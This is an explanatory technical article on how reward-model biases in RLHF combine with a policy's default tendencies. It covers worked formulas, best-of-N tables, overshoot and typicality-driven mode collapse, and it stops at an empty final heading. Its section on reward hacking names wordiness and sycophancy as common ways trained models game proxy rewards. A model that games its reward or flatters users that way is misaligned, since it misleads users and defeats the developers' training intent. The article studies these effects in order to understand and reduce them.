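# Reward model biases and the default tendencies of the policy being trained

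## Reward models, policies and the two kinds of bias

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or honest answer. The scores have systematic biases. For example, many reward models score long answers above short ones even when the extra length adds nothing. Most work on these biases tries to find, measure and remove them in the reward model alone. But the damage a bias does may also depend on the language model being trained. A bonus for length should make a rambling model worse, but it might improve a terse one.

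### From comparisons to a trained model

Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. The process starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions.

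Feedback mostly consists of comparisons. An annotator sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, though Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that even ratings on an eight-point scale have been reduced to a two-way signal for training. Both answers may be wrong, since the marked one only has to be better than the other. Another language model can replace the annotator.

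The reward model then learns to predict these choices. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, works through in detail. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, with $r$ for the score,

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

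When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point gap gives it an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the network to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the recorded choices. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores.

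The formula doesn't account for why annotators chose an answer. If they pick the longer of two equally good answers 73 per cent of the time, then under the best fit the longer one scores one point higher, the same margin a real improvement would get if it won as often.

The last step trains the language model, which researchers call the policy and write $\pi$. For each prompt, a policy is a probability distribution over possible answers. Training raises the average score of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this step:

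$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Casper and colleagues point out that language models often learn to produce nonsense without such a penalty. The objective has an exact solution that contains the reference policy as a factor.

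Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, list three algorithms that developers use for this step:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far each update can move the policy, and compares scores with a second network's forecast of them.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others.
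- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group of answers, and expresses each score in standard deviations above or below the group's average.

Under all of these methods, an answer tends to become more likely when it scores higher than the policy's answers usually do. The scores that drive training are therefore those of the policy's own answers.

A less demanding way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N answers from a policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged and is simple enough to work out by hand, so it is a good way to see how a reward model's bias combines with a policy's habits.

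### The same bonus, three policies

A policy's default tendency, written $p_0$, is the fraction of the reference policy's answers that show a given trait. If eight in ten of its answers are long, $p_0 = 0.8$ for length. A reward model has a bias if it systematically scores answers with a trait higher or lower than the intended goal justifies.

"Does not justify" includes cases where a trait has some value but earns too large a bonus. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts a feature as spurious only if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are fixed. Length often isn't spurious under that definition, because extra sentences sometimes carry information.

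Length is the everyday case. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention (2026)* lists it among several surface features that can raise a score regardless of helpfulness, alongside exclamation marks. Take an assistant whose users would be best served if about 30 per cent of its answers were long. Take also a reward model that scores any long answer above any short one. Best-of-N then returns a long answer whenever at least one of the N draws is long, which happens with probability $1-(1-p_0)^N$. Three invented policies fare very differently:

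| Policy | Long answers by default | After best-of-4 | After best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 80% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| Terse | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| Almost never long | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The bias is reinforcing for the rambling policy, because it favours what the policy already overdoes. It is complementary for the terse policy, because it favours what that policy underdoes, and at N = 4 it brings the rate close to the target. A bias against length would swap the two labels. The bias has little effect on the policy that almost never writes long answers, because there are hardly any for it to select. The bias would also have no effect on a policy that always wrote long answers.

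The terse row also shows that a complementary bias can still do harm. With sixteen draws, the same bonus pushes that policy so far past the 30 per cent target that the rate ends up further from it than it began. A bonus that ignores the prompt can also correct how often a policy writes at length without correcting when it does so, and a user who asked for a date may still get a long answer.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea that a bias can stay idle. It proves that training on a faulty reward and training on the true one produce policies that stay close together if the two rewards differ only on answers that the initial policy rarely gives. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, and the initial probability it allows for the mis-scored answers shrinks exponentially with training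 time. It therefore does not guarantee that a bias that is idle over a short run will stay idle over a long one.

### Reward hacking, and what accuracy leaves out

The score used in training is a proxy reward. The ground truth reward, which would express what people really want, is rarely available. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes the proxy up while the ground truth falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey lists wordiness and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, among the most common forms of reward hacking. A reinforcing bias leads directly to reward hacking, while a complementary bias does so only after the room for improvement is used up, as in the sixteen-draw case.

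Developers mostly judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the model scores the preferred answer above the alternatives. One prominent benchmark, RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts. In most of its categories, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. The answers come from 20 language models or from people.

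The benchmark accuracy calculation does not include the default tendency $p_0$ of the policy to be trained. A reward model with a bonus for length gets the same accuracy figure whether that policy tends to write long or short answers. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, but all the answers in that experiment came from a single policy. The experiment shows that the benchmark can rank reward models for that policy, but it does not test how the results for one reward model change when the policy changes.

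Which of two reward models is more accurate can depend on whether they are tested on the policy's own answers or on other models' answers. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and tested each on both. The one trained only on the policy's own answers correctly ranked 66.0 per cent of that policy's pairs and 63.0 per cent of pairs from a public dataset. The one trained only on the dataset correctly ranked 58.7 and 76.2 per cent. The second reward model would score 13 points higher on a benchmark of other models' answers, but it was 7 points less accurate on the policy's answers, which are the ones it would have to score.

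Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed test set cannot determine whether correcting a reward model's bias will help. They constructed four reference policies and applied the same correction to the same reward model with each. With the first policy, the correction worked cleanly. With the second, it raised the true reward but shifted another bias. With the third, it replaced one bias with another for no net gain, and with the fourth, it lowered the true reward. Every score computed on the fixed test set was identical across the four, including scores that used the true reward. The construction is stylized and the theorem is about corrections to a bias, but a correction is just one way to change a reward model's scores, and a fixed test set contains no more information about the reference policy when the scores change in other ways.

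### An old worry, and how to test it

Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that correlations in the base model can pass into the reward model and back into the policy. For example, if a base model's confident answers are also more often correct, a reward model trained on comparisons of those answers will learn to favor confidence, and training will then make the policy sound more confident. They offered this as an illustration and did not measure the effect. They also noted that it could compound when developers gather fresh feedback on the policy's new answers, because overrated traits take up more and more of the data and underrated ones disappear from it.

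Few outsiders could check reward models for bias in 2023, when Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, criticized developers for seldom releasing the models or evaluating them rigorously. Since then, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has shown formally how raters' preference for agreement carries over into the reward. Razin and colleagues have also found in training runs that the best reward model for one policy need not be the best for another.

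The distinction between reinforcing and complementary bias predicts more than a change in which reward model comes out best. It predicts that, with the reward model held fixed, changing the policy can change the sign of the bias's effect on the ground truth reward or on the distance from a desired rate. The trait may still move the same way in both policies. In the table, best-of-4 made long answers more common for both the rambling policy and the terse one, which took the rambling policy further from the target and the terse one closer to it. A good test needs a comparison run with the bias removed, because a reward model's scores also contain real information about quality. It also needs two policies that start on opposite sides of the target. Lamparth and colleagues advise checking any correction against at least two reference policies of different lineages. This makes opposite starting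 points more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since policies of different lineages can still share a habit.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design in *BiasReducer*, though their aim was to test a method for editing biases out of reward models. They trained two small policies with GRPO on the same reward model. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words for Qwen3-4B and from 301 to 318 for Llama-3.2-3B. With the edited reward model, the averages were 285 and 291 words, so the edit made answers 46 words shorter for Qwen and 27 shorter for Llama. A separate language model graded quality out of ten, and its grades were 0.24 points higher for Qwen with the edited reward model and practically unchanged for Llama.

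The size of the effect therefore depended on the policy, though length changed in the same direction for both. The edit covered several traits at once, so length alone may not explain the difference in quality. The experiment also could not have shown much of a reversal, because the two policies initially differed in length by only 27 words and neither tended to give terse responses that the bonus could correct.

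## How KL-regularized training adds the two biases together

The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective contains a sum of two terms, one for the policy's default tendencies and one for the reward model's biases. For a yes/no trait, this sum can be calculated by hand, and it predicts when the reward model's bias will correct the policy and when it will push the policy too far.

### The exact solution

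Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Multiply the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one again:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a paper on learning to reason from demonstrations, contains a short proof that no other policy does as well. Solving the definition for the score gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting that into the training objective and collecting terms leaves

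$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's answers, reaches the same solution with a Lagrange multiplier.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

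$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the solution stays close to the reference policy when $\beta$ is very large. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the solution concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero however well the answer scores.

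### From single answers to a trait

Now sort the reference policy's answers into those that show a trait and those that don't. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the answers with the trait, and $m_0$ the same average over the rest. The two groups started with probabilities $p_0$ and $1-p_0$, so in the solution their probabilities are $p_0 m_1/Z$ and $(1-p_0)m_0/Z$. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the new rate $p^*$:

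$$\operatorname{logit} p^* = \operatorname{logit} p_0 + \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit, or log-odds, is 0 at a rate of 50 per cent, 1.39 at 80 per cent and −1.39 at 20 per cent.

Suppose the reward model adds a constant $b$ to the score of every answer with the trait. This multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{b/\beta}$ and leaves $m_0$ alone, so the bias moves the log-odds by exactly $b/\beta$, compared with training on the same scores without it. If the rest of the score treats the two groups alike, then

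$$\operatorname{logit} p^* = \operatorname{logit} p_0 + \frac{b}{\beta}.$$

The first term is the policy's default tendency and the second is the reward model's bias. A constant $b$ is a simplified but reasonable stand-in for a preference that most annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that random disagreement tends to average out as the number of labels grows, while a lasting shift in one direction remains in the reward. Their paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

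Take a trait that ought to appear in half of all answers, and a reward model that marks it down by one point, so $b = -1$. The trained policies end up here:

| Rate before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 64% |
| 80% | 60% | 35% | 7% |
| 20% | 8% | 3% | 0.5% |

At $\beta = 1$, the bias lowers both policies by one unit of log-odds. The policy that began at 80 per cent falls to about 60, which is 10 points from the target instead of 30, so the bias is complementary for that policy. The policy that began at 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent, further from the target, so there the bias is reinforcing.

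The formula can also be turned round to find the bias that lands on a target rate $q$:

$$b = \beta\,(\operatorname{logit} q - \operatorname{logit} p_0).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a target of 50 per cent, the first policy needs a bias of −1.39 and the second needs +1.39, so no single reward model can bring both to the target. If the rest of the score already favours the trait, the right-hand side also includes $-\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, with both averages computed before adding the new bias. Setting $q = p_0$ then gives a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, which keeps the rate at its pre-training level. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the same penalty for agreement with users' false beliefs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They prove that this penalty yields the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary result of RLHF among all policies no more sycophantic than the one before training.

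### Overshoot

At $\beta = 0.25$, the policy that began at 80 per cent, 30 points above the target, ends at 7 per cent, 43 points below it, even though the bias pushed it in the right direction. Such a bias leaves the policy closer to the target in log-odds only while $|b|/\beta$ is less than twice the starting distance. For this policy the limit is 2.77, so a one-point bias helps only if $\beta$ is above about 0.36.

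The scale of the scores matters too, because doubling every score has the same effect on the solution as halving $\beta$. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, because the solution depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Ranking accuracy does not measure these gaps. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which cancels a uniform change of scale, but some variants omit this step.

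Lamparth and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a correction to a reward model may go too far. Rescaling the scores fixes the problem if the correction only changed their scale, but it generally doesn't help if the correction removed part of a trait's real value.

### A push that does not stop at the target

Nothing in the term $b/\beta$ refers to the target $q$. The bias pushes as hard on a policy that has reached the target as on one still far from it, and what finally brings the policy to rest is the KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable correctness checks, gives the penalty's pull on a yes/no trait as $-\beta\,p(1-p)(\operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} p_0)$. Set against the simplest form of push from a constant bias, $b\,p(1-p)$, the rate changes over training time $t$ as

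$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\big[\,b - \beta(\operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} p_0)\big].$$

The bracket is zero at $\operatorname{logit} p = \operatorname{logit} p_0 + b/\beta$, the same point as in the exact solution. *Rate or Fate?* uses a more complicated reward term but also finds a single stable resting point for any $\beta$ above zero.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in general, maximizing expected reward itself creates the pressure to concentrate on a few outcomes, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. Without the penalty, a constant bias keeps pushing an outcome's probability towards 0 or 100 per cent.

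A reward for length could avoid this by peaking at, say, 200 words, so that the incentive to change length shrinks as answers approach that point. A reward for a yes/no trait can't do the same, because a reward model that scores one answer at a time has no information about how often the policy shows the trait.

The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, so changing the reference changes the policy that training converges to. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) study "reference resets", which replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. Each completed round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same solution as a single run at $\beta/k$.

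For the policy that began at 80 per cent, with $b/\beta = -1$, the first round takes it to 60 per cent, the second to 35 and the third to about 17. It is 10 points from the target after one round but 33 points away after three, further than at the start. These figures are calculated, not experimental results, and assume that every round runs to completion.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the algebra on the reward itself. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, to summarize Reddit posts, and used a second, larger reward model as a stand-in for the ground truth. One run used $\beta = 0.06$ throughout. The other used $\beta = 0.3$ and reset the reference every 200 steps. By the formula, the two runs should have reached the same proxy reward by step 1,200. Their proxy rewards were roughly similar at that point, but the ground truth reward was much higher in the run with resets. The researchers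 think resets steer training towards policies on which the reward model is more accurate. Two runs that the formula treats as equivalent can therefore produce policies of quite different quality, and those policies may also differ in how often they show a given trait.

### Which answers carry the weight

The log-odds formula covers traits that an answer either has or lacks. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general theorem for any bounded measure $g$ of an answer, such as how strongly it agrees with the user. Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL coefficient. In terms of the coefficient itself, the theorem is

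$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

Training raises $g$ exactly when, among the reference policy's own answers, those with more of $g$ tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$. Nobody can work out this covariance from a reward model alone, since it runs over the answers of a particular policy. For a yes/no trait the theorem reduces to

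$$p^* - p_0 = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

The factor $p_0(1-p_0)$ is 0.25 for a policy at 50 per cent, 0.16 at 80 or 20 per cent, and about 0.01 at 99 or 1 per cent. This is why, at $\beta = 1$, the policy in the table that starts at 99 per cent falls by only two percentage points, while the one that starts at 80 falls by twenty. The log-odds of both policies shift by the same amount, and stronger optimization at $\beta = 0.25$ brings the 99 per cent policy down to 64 per cent.

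The rate in these formulas is for a single prompt, so a policy's average rate across prompts is not enough to predict how it will respond to the bias. A policy that always shows the trait on four prompts out of five and never on the fifth has an average rate of 80 per cent, but $p_0(1-p_0)$ is zero on every prompt, so the bias changes nothing. If a policy instead showed the trait 80 per cent of the time on each prompt, its rate would drop to 60 per cent at $\beta = 1$.

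When optimization is weak, average scores are a good guide. For large $\beta$ the change in the rate is approximately

$$p^* - p_0 \approx \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the mean scores of the reference policy's answers with and without the trait. The sign of this gap correctly predicted the direction of change when Shapira and colleagues tested it on sycophancy with best-of-N.

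Under strong optimization, mean scores can be misleading because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a policy shows a trait in half of its answers, all of which score 1. Of the answers without the trait, 99 per cent score 0 and 1 per cent score 10, so their mean score is only 0.1. With the same reward model and starting policy, training at $\beta = 10$ raises the trait's rate slightly, to 52 per cent, but training at $\beta = 2$ lowers it to 40 per cent. At $\beta = 1$ it falls to about 1 per cent, because the rare answers that score 10 now have nearly all the probability.

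Win rates in paired comparisons can mislead in a different way. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in mean scores equals the average log-odds of winning, so a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90 per cent of the answers with a trait score 1, the other 10 per cent score −10, and every answer without the trait scores 0. Answers with the trait then win about 66 per cent of the comparisons, but their mean score is −0.1.

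Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. The change in $g$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big).$$

If every long answer outscores every short one, this formula reduces to the rate $1-(1-p_0)^N$. Unlike the solution for KL-regularized training, it describes the procedure exactly. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the winning margin doesn't matter. In the example with the rare scores of 10, best-of-4 raises the trait's rate from 50 to 92 per cent, while KL-regularized training at $\beta = 1$ nearly eliminates the trait. Best-of-N lowers the rate below 50 per cent only beyond about 140 draws. A best-of-N experiment with a small N can therefore change the trait's rate in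 the opposite direction from a training run with the same reward model.

### Matched pairs and the policy's own answers

A common way to measure a bias is to write two versions of an answer that differ only in the trait and compare their scores. This isolates $b$, but $b$ alone does not determine whether the rate will rise or fall. For example, suppose a reward model takes off one point when an answer shows its working and gives two points for a correct result. Suppose also that the policy shows its working in half of its answers, and that 90 per cent of those are correct, against 10 per cent of the others.

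Measured on matched pairs, the reward model has a bias of −1 against showing the working. But among the policy's own answers, those with working score 0.8 on average and those without score 0.2. At $\beta = 1$, training raises the share with working from 50 to 60 per cent. Without the bias, the share would have risen to about 80 per cent, so the bias lowered the log-odds of showing the working by exactly one. Someone who looked only at the rates before and after training would conclude that the reward model favours shown working.

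The same difficulty affects statistical estimates of bias. Lamparth and colleagues fit a reward model's scores with a weighted sum of features such as length and confidence, and stress that the weights depend on the collection of answers as well as on the reward model. The weight for showing working would be −1 in a regression that included correctness, but +0.6 on this policy's answers if correctness were left out.

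### From the formula to a training run

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and GRPO only approximately optimize the KL-regularized objective. Real runs also end early. Ackermann and colleagues tried KL coefficients between 0.03 and 0.15 in their instruction-following experiments and stopped each run according to its win rate during training. At $\beta = 0.05$, a one-point bias against a trait lowers its log-odds by 20 in the exact solution, which would take it from 80 per cent of answers to about one in 120 million. A run of several hundred steps is unlikely to get near that. Stopping early acts roughly like using a larger $\beta$, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. The time a run needs also depends on the reward model, and some train a policy very slowly.

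Limited capacity is a separate problem. The derivation lets the policy be any distribution over answers, chosen separately for each prompt, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts and can't represent every distribution. A habit that training strengthens on one kind of prompt may therefore spread to others where the reward model has no bias. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case where answers are either valid or invalid and the network can't represent the ideal solution. As $\beta$ shrinks, even a slight advantage in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the original model. Training then favours policies that repeat a few valid answers, even though the ideal solution would keep the original model's variety. If those answers share a trait, its rate could jump for reasons that have little to do with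 $b$.

Sampling also limits training, as it limited best-of-N for the policy that almost never wrote long answers. In the exact solution at $\beta = 0.05$, a one-point bonus raises a trait's frequency from one answer in a thousand to practically every answer. But with eight sampled answers per prompt, the number Ackermann and colleagues used, fewer than one prompt in a hundred yields an answer with the trait for the reward model to score.

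## Rewards that favour text the policy already finds likely

A bonus for familiar text is the purest case of a reinforcing bias, because it favours whichever answers the policy was already most likely to give. The direction in which it pushes therefore depends on the policy, whereas a constant bonus for a trait pushes every policy the same way.

Such a bonus could help explain mode collapse, in which a trained model gives one or a few answers where many would do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 2026 paper, reports that when the prompt called for an even spread over several options, more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the log-odds gap between options exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. The paper traces the failure to post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into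 an assistant.

### How much annotators prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that much of this collapse begins with the annotators. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and tend to believe what is easy to read. If annotators carry these habits into their comparisons, they will favour conventional text even when it is no better, which the paper calls typicality bias.

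To measure it, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured familiarity as the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model, one trained only to predict text. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see how well a gap in familiarity predicted which answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The weight on familiarity, written $\alpha$, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average gap to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

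The effect is well established in that dataset, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organization, so some of the weight may reflect real quality. This caution applies more strongly to a second test on four other preference datasets, where answers were not matched for correctness. In those datasets, the preferred answer was also the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 labelled one of the four, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters.

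### Raising the policy to a power

Suppose that the reward is the true value of an answer plus a bonus for familiarity, and that the reference policy itself measures familiarity:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

In the exact solution of KL-regularized training, the bonus becomes $e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, which combines with the reference policy already there:

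$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Between two answers of equal true value, training therefore multiplies the log-odds by $1+\alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha = \beta$ the exponent is 2 and the odds are squared. A policy that chose between two equally good jokes 80/20 has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or about 94/6. A negative $\alpha$, a bonus for unfamiliar text, has the opposite effect:

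| Split before training | α = β | α = −β/2 | α = −β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 60/40 | 69/31 | 55/45 | 50/50 |
| 80/20 | 94/6 | 67/33 | 50/50 |
| 99/1 | 99.99/0.01 | 91/9 | 50/50 |

The measured values of $\alpha$ can't be used directly in this formula, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the HelpSteer estimate is for the average per token. If all answers are $L$ tokens long, a weight of $\alpha$ on the average equals a weight of $\alpha/L$ on the total, so the exponent is $1+\alpha/(L\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 1.57 for a 20-token joke and only 1.06 for a 200-token answer. The 80/20 split would become about 90/10 for the jokes but only 81/19 for the longer answers. If the estimate holds for other kinds of text, typicality bias should matter most for short answers.

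The derivation also assumes that the text annotators find familiar is the text the policy already makes likely. If a different model $m$ describes their taste better, the solution contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,m(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$ instead. For example, if the policy splits 80/20 between two answers and $m$ splits them 20/80, training at $\alpha = \beta$ brings the policy to 50/50. A preference for familiar text can therefore make the policy's probabilities more even when they differ from $m$'s. Reward models that favour the style of their own model family could have a similar effect.

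Zhang and colleagues use the formula to infer the last step, that annotators' taste leads to collapsed policies. Other causes certainly contribute too. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers and no reward model is involved.

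Much of the original diversity can also be recovered after collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that asking models for several answers at once, with a probability for each, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time.

### A perfect reward and a lopsided policy

Removing typicality bias from the reward would lower the exponent to 1, but the reference policy would remain in the solution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show how much difference the reference policy can make even when the reward model's scores reproduce people's preferences exactly.

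Consider a prompt with two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A 99 times as often as B, but 60 per cent of people prefer B. A perfect reward model then scores B higher by $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$. At $\beta = 1$ the odds of A after training are

$$\frac{99}{1} \times \frac{40}{60} = 66,$$

so the policy still gives A about 98.5 per cent of the time. The reward pushed in the right direction, but by far too little. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this preference collapse, in which the policy practically ignores some people's preferences. In this example it ignores the majority's.

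A smaller $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy gives A 63 per cent of the time, and at $\beta = 0.05$ only 3 per cent. The rate passes through the intended 40 per cent near $\beta = 0.08$, but a prompt with different starting odds would need a different value. If people were evenly divided, the scores would be equal and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 for any $\beta$.

The same thing happens when a checker gives every correct solution the same reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective itself then specifies a collapsed result. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, so a policy that strongly favoured one correct method will continue to favour it. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reference policy's bias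 persists when other common measures of divergence replace KL.

### The bias that cancels the reference policy

The last column of the table suggests a remedy. Setting $\alpha = -\beta$ makes the exponent zero, so the reference policy drops out:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\left(r_{\text{true}}(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)/\beta} = e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the biased reward changes the odds of A in the example to 40 to 60, matching people's preferences, which the accurate reward fails to do. Judged alone, though, the biased reward model looks defective. It penalises A by $\log 99 \approx 4.6$ points relative to B only because the policy already gives A a higher probability, and it would rank B above A far more decisively than people do.

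The correction only suits the policy it was made for. If a developer used the same scores to train a second policy that began at 50/50, the odds of A would be $1 \times \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{40}{60}$, so that policy would give A less than 1 per cent of the time. With the accurate reward, it would have given A 40 per cent of the time.

Xiao and colleagues reach the same result by changing the penalty instead of the reward. They looked for a term $R(\pi)$, depending on the policy's own probability for an answer, that makes the best policy match the preferences, so that $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$. At the optimum, a Lagrange multiplier gives $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = \text{constant}$. Replacing $r$ with $\log \pi$ plus a constant and differentiating leaves

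$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0.$$

The solution is $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy's answers, this is the entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The paper calls this method preference matching. The two remedies give the same objective at $\beta = 1$, because adding $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward cancels the $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the KL penalty and leaves $r - \log \pi$.

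*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related fix that divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. The policy then produces outcomes with probabilities proportional to their rewards. The KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse, and only controls how close the policy stays to the reference policy.

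### What happened in training

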